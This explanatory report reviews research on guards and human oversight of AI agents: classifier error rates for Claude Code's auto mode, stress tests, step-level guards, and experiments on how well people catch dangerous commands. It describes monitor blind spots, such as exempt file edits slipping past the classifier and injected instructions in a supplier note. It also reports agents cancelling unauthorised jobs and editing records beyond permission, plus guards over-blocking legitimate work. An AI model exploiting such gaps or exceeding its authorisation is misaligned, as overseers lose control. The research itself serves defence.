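- If the target of an action has disappeared, the harness discards the action.
- After an action, the harness takes the next screenshot as soon as the screen settles, without waiting for a fixed pause to end.

On 100 OSWorld tasks, the system cut the time spent on everything except reasoning by 33%, while the success rate stayed about the same (68.0% compared with 66.3%). On 49 web tasks with changing screens, a large agent's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of only about two tasks.

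The paper's measure of wasted time fell by 53%, but it combines idle waiting with stale actions and premature screenshots, so these results do not show how many stale actions the system prevented. Much of the time saved may come from shorter pauses.

The delay in this experiment came from the agent's own reasoning, but a guard that delays each action extends the same gap. StepGuard's 0.6 seconds would lengthen a gap of 6.51 seconds by 9%, and the SAFETY SENTRY guard's 1.57 seconds by 24%. The guard's verdict can also become outdated, because it depends on what was true when the check began.

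Waiting for a person creates a much longer gap. Suppose the refund agent requests approval for a payment at noon, a colleague refunds the same customer by hand at half past twelve, and the manager approves the request at one o'clock. The approval would be reasonable given what the prompt showed, but the shop would pay the customer twice. A fixed rule could prevent this by looking up the payment again just before the harness sends the money, adding very little delay.

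### What the timings leave out

**Network and queueing time.** Pal and colleagues wanted each check to take less than 100 milliseconds. Models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic could not consistently meet this limit because of delays in the network and on the providers' servers.

Requests may also queue at a guard that serves many agents. If the guard takes 0.6 seconds per check on average, handles one request at a time and receives 90 requests a minute, the queueing formula from the previous section gives an average wait of 5.4 seconds, nine times as long as the check. Servers that process several requests together would have shorter waits, but the delay for a single call is not enough to calculate how much shorter.

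After a guard blocks a call, it also has to check whatever the agent tries next, and per-task times include some of this extra checking. In Zheng and colleagues' test, ShieldAgent-THU took 49% longer than StepGuard per call but more than twice as long per task (5.25 seconds against 2.53), because it also checked more calls per task (5.86 against 4.22). Some of the extra calls may have been retries after false blocks, and others may have served an attacker's goal, since ShieldAgent-THU let many more attacks through.

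A guard can also shorten a run. In Mou and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, an agent based on GPT-4o took an average of 6.37 steps per task without a guard and 3.79 with feedback from TS-Guard. They attribute the difference to unguarded agents that went on to pursue the attacker's task. At 4 seconds a step, this would save about 10 seconds, while the checks would add about 5. The feedback also made the agent's input 36% longer, which takes extra time to process. If nobody attacked the agent, the guard would add these delays without this saving.

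The SAFETY SENTRY guard's 1.57-second delay includes writing a question to the user but not waiting for the answer. Asking was the correct decision in 34% of the steps in the paper's test set. If the guard asked at each of those steps and each answer took 30 seconds, waiting would add an average of about 10 seconds per step, more than six times the guard's own delay. Ordinary work probably contains far fewer doubtful steps, but even if only one step in 20 needed an answer, waiting would add about as much delay as the guard.

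None of these timing tests included users who could disable the guard. A disabled guard catches nothing, so a faster guard with a higher miss rate may protect people better overall if fewer users disable it. Suppose a slow guard misses 5% of harmful actions and 20% of users disable it, while a fast one misses 15% and 2% disable it. If all users face similar risks, 24% of harmful actions get through with the slow guard and about 17% with the fast one.

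Uber's limit of 100 milliseconds does not help to estimate what share of users would turn off a guard at a given delay, because it is a design target and the company decides whether the check runs. A direct test would give groups of users the same guard with different artificial delays and record how many in each group turn it off.

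## Simulated and replayed tests of whether checks stop harm without stopping work

Researchers test the accuracy of guards in two main ways. In a simulated test, an agent works on tasks in a test environment, with and without the guard. The researchers count how many tasks end in harm, how many the agent completes and how many acceptable actions the guard blocks. In a replayed test, the guard classifies actions from earlier runs, and the researchers compare its classifications with the actions' labels.

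Replay takes few resources and can use actions from real work, but it does not show what happens after a block. If a guard stops the refund agent's €180 payment at call 23, a replayed test counts one correct block. A simulation also shows what the agent does next, which might be to refund the correct €45 or to send the €180 in two smaller payments. However, someone has to invent the simulated tasks, which may not resemble ordinary work.

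Overall accuracy can be misleading in both kinds of test. In a replayed test by Zheng and colleagues, a guard called Qwen3-Guard caught none of the unsafe tool calls from AgentDojo, yet it judged about 71% of all calls correctly because most were safe.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode is a useful case to follow in detail, because Anthropic has published both its design and its error rates, and outside researchers have tested it. According to Anthropic, each proposed action goes through these steps:

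1. **Permission rules.** Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's own rules allow, apart from the overly broad rules that auto mode sets aside.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in its project folder without a check. Anthropic's reasoning is that users can review these edits through version control, which keeps a history of changes.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a model that answers yes or no in a single token. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
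4. **Slower classifier.** If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same input again and reasons about it before reaching a verdict.
5. **Response to a block.** The agent tries another approach, until three blocks in a row or 20 in a session return Claude Code to manual approval. Without a user interface, Claude Code ends the process instead.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to influence the classifier's decision, and removed the tool results to defend against prompt injection. Including both also made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed even fewer of these actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly requested.

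Anthropic accepts that this design leaves the classifier without some of the facts it needs. For example, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

### Anthropic's test of the classifier

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for three sets of actions:

| Actions | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
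|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to send data outside | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower stage removed about 95% of the filter's false blocks. It also cleared about one in nine of the 52 overeager actions that the filter had correctly flagged.

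The false-block rate is fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, so its interval runs from about 9% to 30%. It is also uncertain because Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore contains no overreach that went unnoticed, which could well be harder for a classifier to catch too.

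In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes) does not by itself authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the existing history. Anthropic tried to correct this by revising the classifier's instructions, but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

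Anthropic therefore judges the 17% against the level of oversight that auto mode replaces. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that were deliberately unclear about what the agent was allowed to change. The requests covered four maintenance tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared computing cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. They varied in wording, from explicit commands to vague hints, in how many items they could cover, and in whether a mistake would affect a development system or a live one.

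In one request, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". The cluster contains several jobs with similar names, including some that the agent must leave alone. A fixed rule based on the ticket, owner and system determines which jobs the agent may cancel, so the correct answer does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the request.

The agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something. A second model labelled each action using the fixed rule, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

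| How auto mode handled the action | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked it | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edit, exempt from the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The exempt edits were a problem because the test environments kept their lists of jobs, services and stored files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it edited the list directly, and auto mode treated this like any other change to the project. If the refund shop kept its order database as a file in the agent's project folder, the agent could edit all five order records without the classifier checking the changes.

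Having the classifier check the exempt edits too would have helped only a little. If it had caught the same share of unauthorised edits there as elsewhere, it would have stopped about 15 of the 51, and the overall miss rate would still have been 70%.

The classifier blocked actions more often on live systems than on development systems, but it was no better at telling permitted targets from forbidden ones. Its miss rate was lower on live systems (75% instead of 88%), but its false-block rate was higher (35% instead of 9%). Ji and colleagues suggest that auto mode could ask for confirmation in risky cases like these instead of refusing.

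The agent also safely completed about as many tasks with auto mode (42 of 128) as with all permission checks turned off (38). Each request ran only once per setting, so the difference of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

### Why both results can be right

Anthropic's small sample cannot explain the gap between the two miss rates. Ji and colleagues found a miss rate of 70.3% even among the actions that the classifier checked, which is far above the upper end of Anthropic's interval.

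The error rates differ mainly because the tests used different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases were conspicuous enough for someone to notice. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side under similar names, and a classifier without access to tool results often cannot tell which job belongs to whom. Both tests also point to a weakness in judging consent, since most of the misses that Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent and the stress test consisted entirely of cases where consent was unclear. Ji and colleagues see the gap as a sign that error rates depend on the workload, not as a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

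The same applies to false blocks. Anthropic's 10,000 calls were ordinary work, much of which presumably looked harmless, whereas the authorised actions in the stress test were deletions, cancellations and restarts, which look risky even when the user wants them.

A user's miss rate therefore depends on the mix of cases, which neither test measured. If one in ten unauthorised actions resembled those in the stress test and the rest resembled Anthropic's sample, auto mode would miss about 23%. If half resembled those in the stress test, it would miss 49%.

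Auto mode has also changed since both tests. By August 2026, Anthropic had added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets externally. The classifier now receives some of the facts it previously lacked, including whether a code upload will be public and whether a command might discard unsaved work. Anthropic's examples of these facts do not include who owns a cluster job, which mattered in the stress test.

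In adversarial tests, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after these improvements. In a separate evaluation, none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This result mostly reflects the models' own resistance, since only about one attack in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. In Anthropic's comparison with human testers, the newer classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

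### Training guards to balance both errors

Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on groups of runs that were identical up to a certain step. In one version the agent then took an unsafe action, and in the others it either refused or found a safe way to continue. The guard therefore had to judge the action itself rather than the steps before it. They also trained it on separate harmless runs that used the same tools, so that it would not learn to treat a tool as dangerous in itself.

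After this first stage of training, StepGuard blocked too much. Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to whichever group of actions, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 8 percentage points, compared with 13 under the standard form of the same training method. Agents guarded by the new version completed up to 6.7 percentage points more of their work, while attack success rose by only 0.3 points.

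In simulated tests on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the rate of successful attacks by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points. The first figure is relative, so if 20 of 100 attacks succeeded without a guard, four or five would still succeed with StepGuard. These benchmarks also test prompt injection, so the results do not show whether StepGuard would catch an honest mistake such as the refund agent's misreading of the returns policy.

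### Intervening before the harmful step

Some harm builds up over several steps that look acceptable on their own. For example, an agent might find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to that folder. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard for such cases. The guard updates a compact numerical summary of the run with every action and uses it to estimate whether the next action would cause harm directly and whether the run as a whole is heading towards harm. It can then allow the action, block it or hold it when the evidence is weaker.

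On SafetyDrift, a benchmark for gradually increasing risk, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. These percentages are consistent with only 27 runs of each type, which would mean one late or missed intervention and one false alarm.

Lin and colleagues had trained the guard and set its thresholds on separate runs from SafetyDrift, and it did less well on other benchmarks with the same thresholds. On AgentDojo it detected 76.9% of unsafe runs but raised false alarms in 29.4% of safe ones. On ASSE-Security, which covers data leaks and unauthorised access, it intervened before the first harmful action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. These benchmarks mostly contain immediate dangers that give less warning, so some drop was to be expected. The higher false-alarm rates suggest that operators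 would need to adjust the thresholds to their own agents, as Lin and colleagues recommend.

DreamGuard's false-alarm rate is a share of runs, so it is not directly comparable with Anthropic's false-block rate per call.

Intervening earlier is especially valuable when the harmful step triggers an action outside the system, such as a payment. If a guard held the refund run at call 22, when the agent writes the wrong decision into the database, the shop could correct the record before any money left its account.

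### Fixed rules compared with model verifiers

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in a simulated shop like the one in the refund example. Simulated customers pressed an agent to take actions that the shop's policy forbade, such as sending a new gift card to an outside email address without prior approval. The agent failed if it took a forbidden action or if the shop's final records did not match the correct outcome. An agent that refused everything therefore failed when the customer was entitled to something else.

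The test compared two guards for actions that change the shop's records. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules, written from the policy, to the proposed action, the database and earlier tool results, so it cannot catch a violation that is evident only from the conversation. Policy-Guard gives a language model the policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for the tool in question.

| Average over six agents | No guard | Tool-Guard (fixed rules) | Policy-Guard (model) |
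|---|---|---|---|
| Failures under attack | 39.3% | 30.9% | 29.9% |
| Refusals of the forbidden request | 58.7% | 66.8% | 67.4% |
| Combined score | 54.7% | 63.3% | 56.8% |

The combined score measures whether an agent refuses forbidden requests and still does legitimate work. Each attack has one or more matching legitimate tasks. If the agent safely refuses the attack but completes only half of the matching tasks, it receives half a point.

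Policy-Guard prevented failures at a rate only one percentage point higher than Tool-Guard, a difference too small to mean much. The guards differed more in how much legitimate work agents completed. Dividing the combined score by the refusal rate suggests that agents completed about 93% of the matching legitimate tasks without a guard, 95% with Tool-Guard and 84% with Policy-Guard. This measures false blocks only indirectly, because an agent can also fail a legitimate task for other reasons.

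These results favour starting with fixed rules when a shop has a clear written policy, but about three in ten attacks still succeeded with either guard.

### Judging a command by its effects

A guard that reads only the text of a command may not have enough information to judge it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears old build files and then rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command removes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another.

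The CAPER system runs each command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated container, then runs the command there without network access. A model receives a short report of the effects, such as changed files, reads of stored passwords and attempted connections, and compares them with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

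Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks in which a program does what the user asked but also secretly damages a file. To measure false blocks, they gave each task a safe twin with the same request and command but without the harmful code, so blocking the command in a safe twin was always a mistake.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
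|---|---|---|
| No approval step | 71.6% | None |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, the approving model prevented much of the harm, but only by blocking most of the harmless programs too. Adding predicted effects reduced harm further but did not reduce the false blocks. The model could tell a dangerous task from its harmless twin only when it was given observed effects. This benchmark suits CAPER particularly well, because Wu and colleagues designed it around effects that the command does not reveal.

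They also used SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 coding tasks that run entirely through shell commands. CAPER reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the share completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. More runs ended with the agent declining the task or pausing to ask the user. Wu and colleagues count these runs as safe outcomes, and the total of safe outcomes stayed about the same, but some of these runs would be a loss for a user who wanted the work finished.

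A poor guard can do more harm than no guard. With TS-Guard, 94.1% of the dangerous tasks with hidden code ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when commands needed no approval. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands in this benchmark but stopped the harmful command in only 9% of the dangerous tasks. It may have increased harm because it often stopped the agent from inspecting a program before running it.

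Wu and colleagues also included auto mode in their comparison. With it, harm still occurred in 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the tasks with hidden code, and it blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. However, they ran its classifier, with Anthropic's rules and procedure, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Anthropic's March test used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Auto mode as Anthropic supplies it may therefore do better or worse.

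The comparison between the two methods is more reliable because both used the same agent and the same approving model. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and 6.9% on the tasks with hidden code.

CAPER can only try out actions whose effects stay inside the container. The refund agent could test a database write this way, but not a real payment. CAPER checks only shell commands and leaves direct file edits to the harness, so it would not close the gap that Ji and colleagues found. A malicious program could also detect the test environment and delay its harmful behaviour.

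### Guards that can also ask

When a request is unclear, both allowing and blocking an action can be wrong. The SAFETY SENTRY guard therefore chooses between executing the action, asking the user and refusing. Asking was correct in 34% of its test steps, so a guard that could only allow or block would be wrong in at least 34% of them.

Many requests in the stress test of auto mode also call for asking the user a question, such as whether to cancel only the job for one ticket. Tests of guards that can ask questions should also count unnecessary ones, because a guard that asked about everything would make no misses or false blocks itself but would leave every decision to a person.

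How much human review an agent needs depends on more than its accuracy. In the READY evaluation, two agents differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

A gap like this can arise when one agent's errors are easier to find. Suppose two agents each make 20 mistakes in 100 tasks, the shop can accept five, and a reviewer corrects every mistake in the tasks she sees. She then has to correct 15 mistakes for each agent. This takes 30 checks if half of the tasks a guard selects for review contain a mistake, as they might for the first agent, but 40 if only three in eight do, as they might for the second.

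## Experiments with people who approve or review agents' actions

The last calculation assumed a reviewer who corrects every mistake she sees. Several experiments have tested how far real people fall short of this, mostly by showing them known errors or dangerous actions and counting how many they caught. Catch rates ranged from 14% to 76%, depending on what people saw, how much of it was bad and how long they took.

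### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic published the largest of these experiments in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to work in a test environment for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approval did no damage. Auto mode judged the same commands.

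| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The 95% interval for the testers is about 12% to 16%, so chance cannot explain the gap. The programmer Simon Willison points out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

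Requiring a person to approve every command in addition to auto mode would have added little. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to spot too.

These figures cover only misses. Anthropic does not report how many routine prompts the testers rejected, or how many routine actions auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Auto mode's 0.4% false-block rate from March was measured on an older version and on other people's work.

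The testers' catch rate also fell during the sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain this, but so could differences between testers. Testers who quickly approve everything get through more prompts in an hour than those who read them, so they may be overrepresented among those who reached the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say that the vendor randomized the length of the sessions or the position of the command. A cleaner test would be to randomly assign each tester to get the command at, for example, the 10th or the 60th prompt, and keep everyone working until they reach it.

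Fatigue can explain only a small part of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts already approved about five in six dangerous commands. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell much more slowly than in Turan's simulation, by roughly a quarter of a percentage point per prompt instead of two, although it started from a far lower level.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the experiment and published it to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. The testers had nothing to lose. An engineer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, or might be even more used to clicking "approve". It is also unclear how much the testers knew about software, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the chart caption that Willison describes. Anthropic still recommends that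 people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which the experiment did not include.

### What the prompt shows

Even an attentive person can approve a harmful action if the approval prompt doesn't show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of file damage by agents and found 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

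Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more informative prompts lead to better decisions. In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the action is a violation only because of the file's history.

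They compared four kinds of prompt:

- The first gave a short description of the action.
- The second added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third also quoted the user's original restriction and listed all earlier steps in order of time.
- The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the consequence. Directly above the buttons, a statement told the reviewer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now transfer it to the auditor. The statement linked to the steps that supported it and left it to the reviewer to decide whether this broke the restriction.

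Eighty unpaid volunteers recruited through social media took part, with 20 for each kind of prompt. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them violations, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Prompt | Miss rate | False-block rate | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and log of steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
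| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The prompts in the last two rows present the same facts but organise them differently. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, the miss rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence-based prompt, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so better organisation may have no effect on misses. The evidence that it saves time is slightly stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision and an interval of 0.1 to 11.0 seconds. With each prompt, reviewers missed 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

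Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The miss rate was 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the short description. Hossain and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for this difference and did not preregister their analysis, but the difference is nearly three times as large as the effect of organising the information.

More information also made reviewers slower and more reluctant to approve legitimate requests. We can apply the rule for when asking is worthwhile to the earlier example, in which unreviewed actions need an average of 180 seconds of repair each and a wrongly rejected action wastes ten minutes. Replacing the short description with the consequence-based prompt would save about 55 seconds of repair per action, but it would add 17 seconds of reading and about 35 seconds lost to wrongly rejected actions. The net saving would be only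 about 3 seconds per action.

Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because half of the requests in the experiment were violations, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. This may also be why participants given the short description caught 45% of the violations, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command in a session of routine ones.

The consequence-based prompt depends on software that records what the agent did and works out where each file came from. Every statement that participants saw was correct. In a separate test without people, the software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported that evidence was missing for six. A reviewer who has learned to trust the statements might approve a missed violation more readily than a reviewer who doesn't see them. Hossain and colleagues say that an experiment with deliberately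 wrong statements is a necessary next step.

They also used the same software as an automatic gate that blocked every violation it detected and every case it could not resolve. For one agent, the share of attack runs that ended in an unauthorised effect fell from 43% to 5%, while completed legitimate runs fell from 104 to 100 of 120. They suggest letting the gate handle the clear cases and sending a person only the unresolved ones, with a note on which evidence is missing.

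### Reviewing finished work

Someone who reviews an agent's work at the end can see all of it and take minutes instead of seconds. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that looks things up on websites.

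In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In the most common error, which occurred in six attempts, the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed.

The second study tested three ways to summarise a run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. These rates are only loosely comparable because each summary came with different tasks, but participants' explanations also suggest that the flowchart was less helpful for spotting wrong answers. Several accepted a wrong answer because the steps that led to it looked reasonable.

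For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into a new interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant screenshot or text in the record of the run. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the new interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves and took nearly four minutes per answer.

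| | Standard interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements. The paper's figures imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgements came from accepting more right answers. Participants recognised wrong answers faster with the new interface, but with so few people, the interval for the time saved includes zero.

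The rise in misplaced confidence was the largest effect, but its interval is also wide, from almost no effect to a very large one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the checklist's green check marks may have contributed to this confidence. They wrote the checklist entries by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a check mark next to it.

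Unlike these participants, programmers can run the finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how much this helps. They analysed results from 36 people who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a defect that made the supplied checks fail and a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

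Participants repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They were not careless in any obvious sense:

| Stage reached in tasks with a silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Participant checked more than the study required | 65 |
| The check concerned a specific requirement of the task | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
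| Participant repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a member's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. The refund shop's manager could make the same mistake if she checked only that each of the five claims had a payment and a matching email. She would miss the overpayments, which show up only when she compares the amounts with the damaged items.

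Here too, participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill also seems to matter, with a repair rate of 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

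After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had worked. Their repair rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better, but did not check more often. The feedback may have taught them what to look for, but no group continued without it, so the improvement may have come from practice instead.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants repaired a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came directly after a visible one, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it is confirmed, an occasional planted error would do little to keep reviewers alert.

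### Checking at intervals

A person can also check the agent's work at a few points during the run. This catches errors earlier than a final review and takes less attention than approving every step. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where to place such checks, then tested the schedule with 48 people.

They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Most followed the same sequence. They looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The expected time for a stretch of steps between two checks is therefore

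confirmation time + the sum, over each step m in the stretch, of P(first error at m) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the steps from m to the check).

Longer stretches between checks mean fewer confirmations, but errors take longer to find and leave more work to redo. The method works backwards from the last step, calculating for each point in the run which next check gives the lowest expected total time.

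In the experiment, participants supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. They did each task twice, once with the calculated checks and once with a single check at the end, and Zhou and colleagues balanced the order. The calculated checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the calculated checks.

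Zhou and colleagues used an unreliable agent in this experiment. They set its success rate at 87.5–93% per step, so that only about a third of runs would be free of errors, and put an error into six of each participant's seven trials. At a 99% success rate per step, 89% of 12-step runs would contain no error, and most intermediate checks would find nothing. The experiment shows that some intermediate checking saved time, but no group confirmed every step or used evenly spaced checks, so it doesn't show how much the calculated schedule contributed.

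The method also assumes that people recognise an error when they check, and that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. Both assumptions can fail. In the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The refund run shows how the second assumption can fail. If the manager checked after each claim, she would find the misreading of call 21 at call 24, and the agent would have to redo four calls instead of 20, but the first €180 would already have left the account at call 23. Minimising working time gives no reason to place a check before that payment. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

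### Why people step in unprompted

Users can also interrupt an agent on their own initiative. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as each completed 20 tasks with a web agent, including 10 of their own choice. Participants could pause the agent, act in its place and hand control back.

Participants stepped in for three reasons. Some corrected mistakes, such as the agent repeating the same useless action. Some took over on pages the agent could not handle well, such as those with complicated menus. Others intervened over preferences that the agent had ignored or that they had never stated. Several participants realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one.

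This last kind supports Wang and colleagues' argument that a judging model does not know everything the user wants. No guard could have found the preferred brand in its input, because the user had not yet thought of it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues similarly observed participants changing their idea of a correct result during the task. Neither finding applies much to dangerous commands, though, because a guard can often recognise them without knowing the user's tastes.

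People also differed in how closely they supervised. Guo and colleagues divided them into four groups: some rarely intervened, some intervened often, some made brief corrections and handed control back, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. Supervision probably also varies with the situation, since the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said their monitoring depended on risk, trust, time and fatigue.

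Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, so that an agent could ask the user at those moments. Their best model predicted 85.3% of steps correctly, the same share as a rule that always predicted no intervention, but the model did identify some interventions. In a follow-up with 16 people, users rated an agent with such a model 36.8% higher on average than users had rated the earlier agent. Only four of the 16 had used both agents, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to them.

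Even a perfect prediction of this kind would offer limited protection, because it would reproduce what users already do. An agent that learned from Anthropic's testers would not ask about most of the dangerous commands, since the testers did not object to them. Guo and colleagues had to leave the most passive group out of the training data because its data contained no interventions to learn from.

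### How the designs compare

| When the person decides | Study | People | Bad items caught | Acceptable items rejected | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before one command | Anthropic | 1,053 | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Before one action, with four kinds of prompt | Hossain and colleagues | 80 | 45–76% | 8–14% | 16–39 s |
| At intervals during the run | Zhou and colleagues | 48 | Not reported | Not reported | Varied with the interval |
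| After the run, answers from websites | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 12 | 54% | 0–8% | Nearly 4 min |
| After the run, code with silent defects | Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 | 39% | Not reported | 6–11 min per task |

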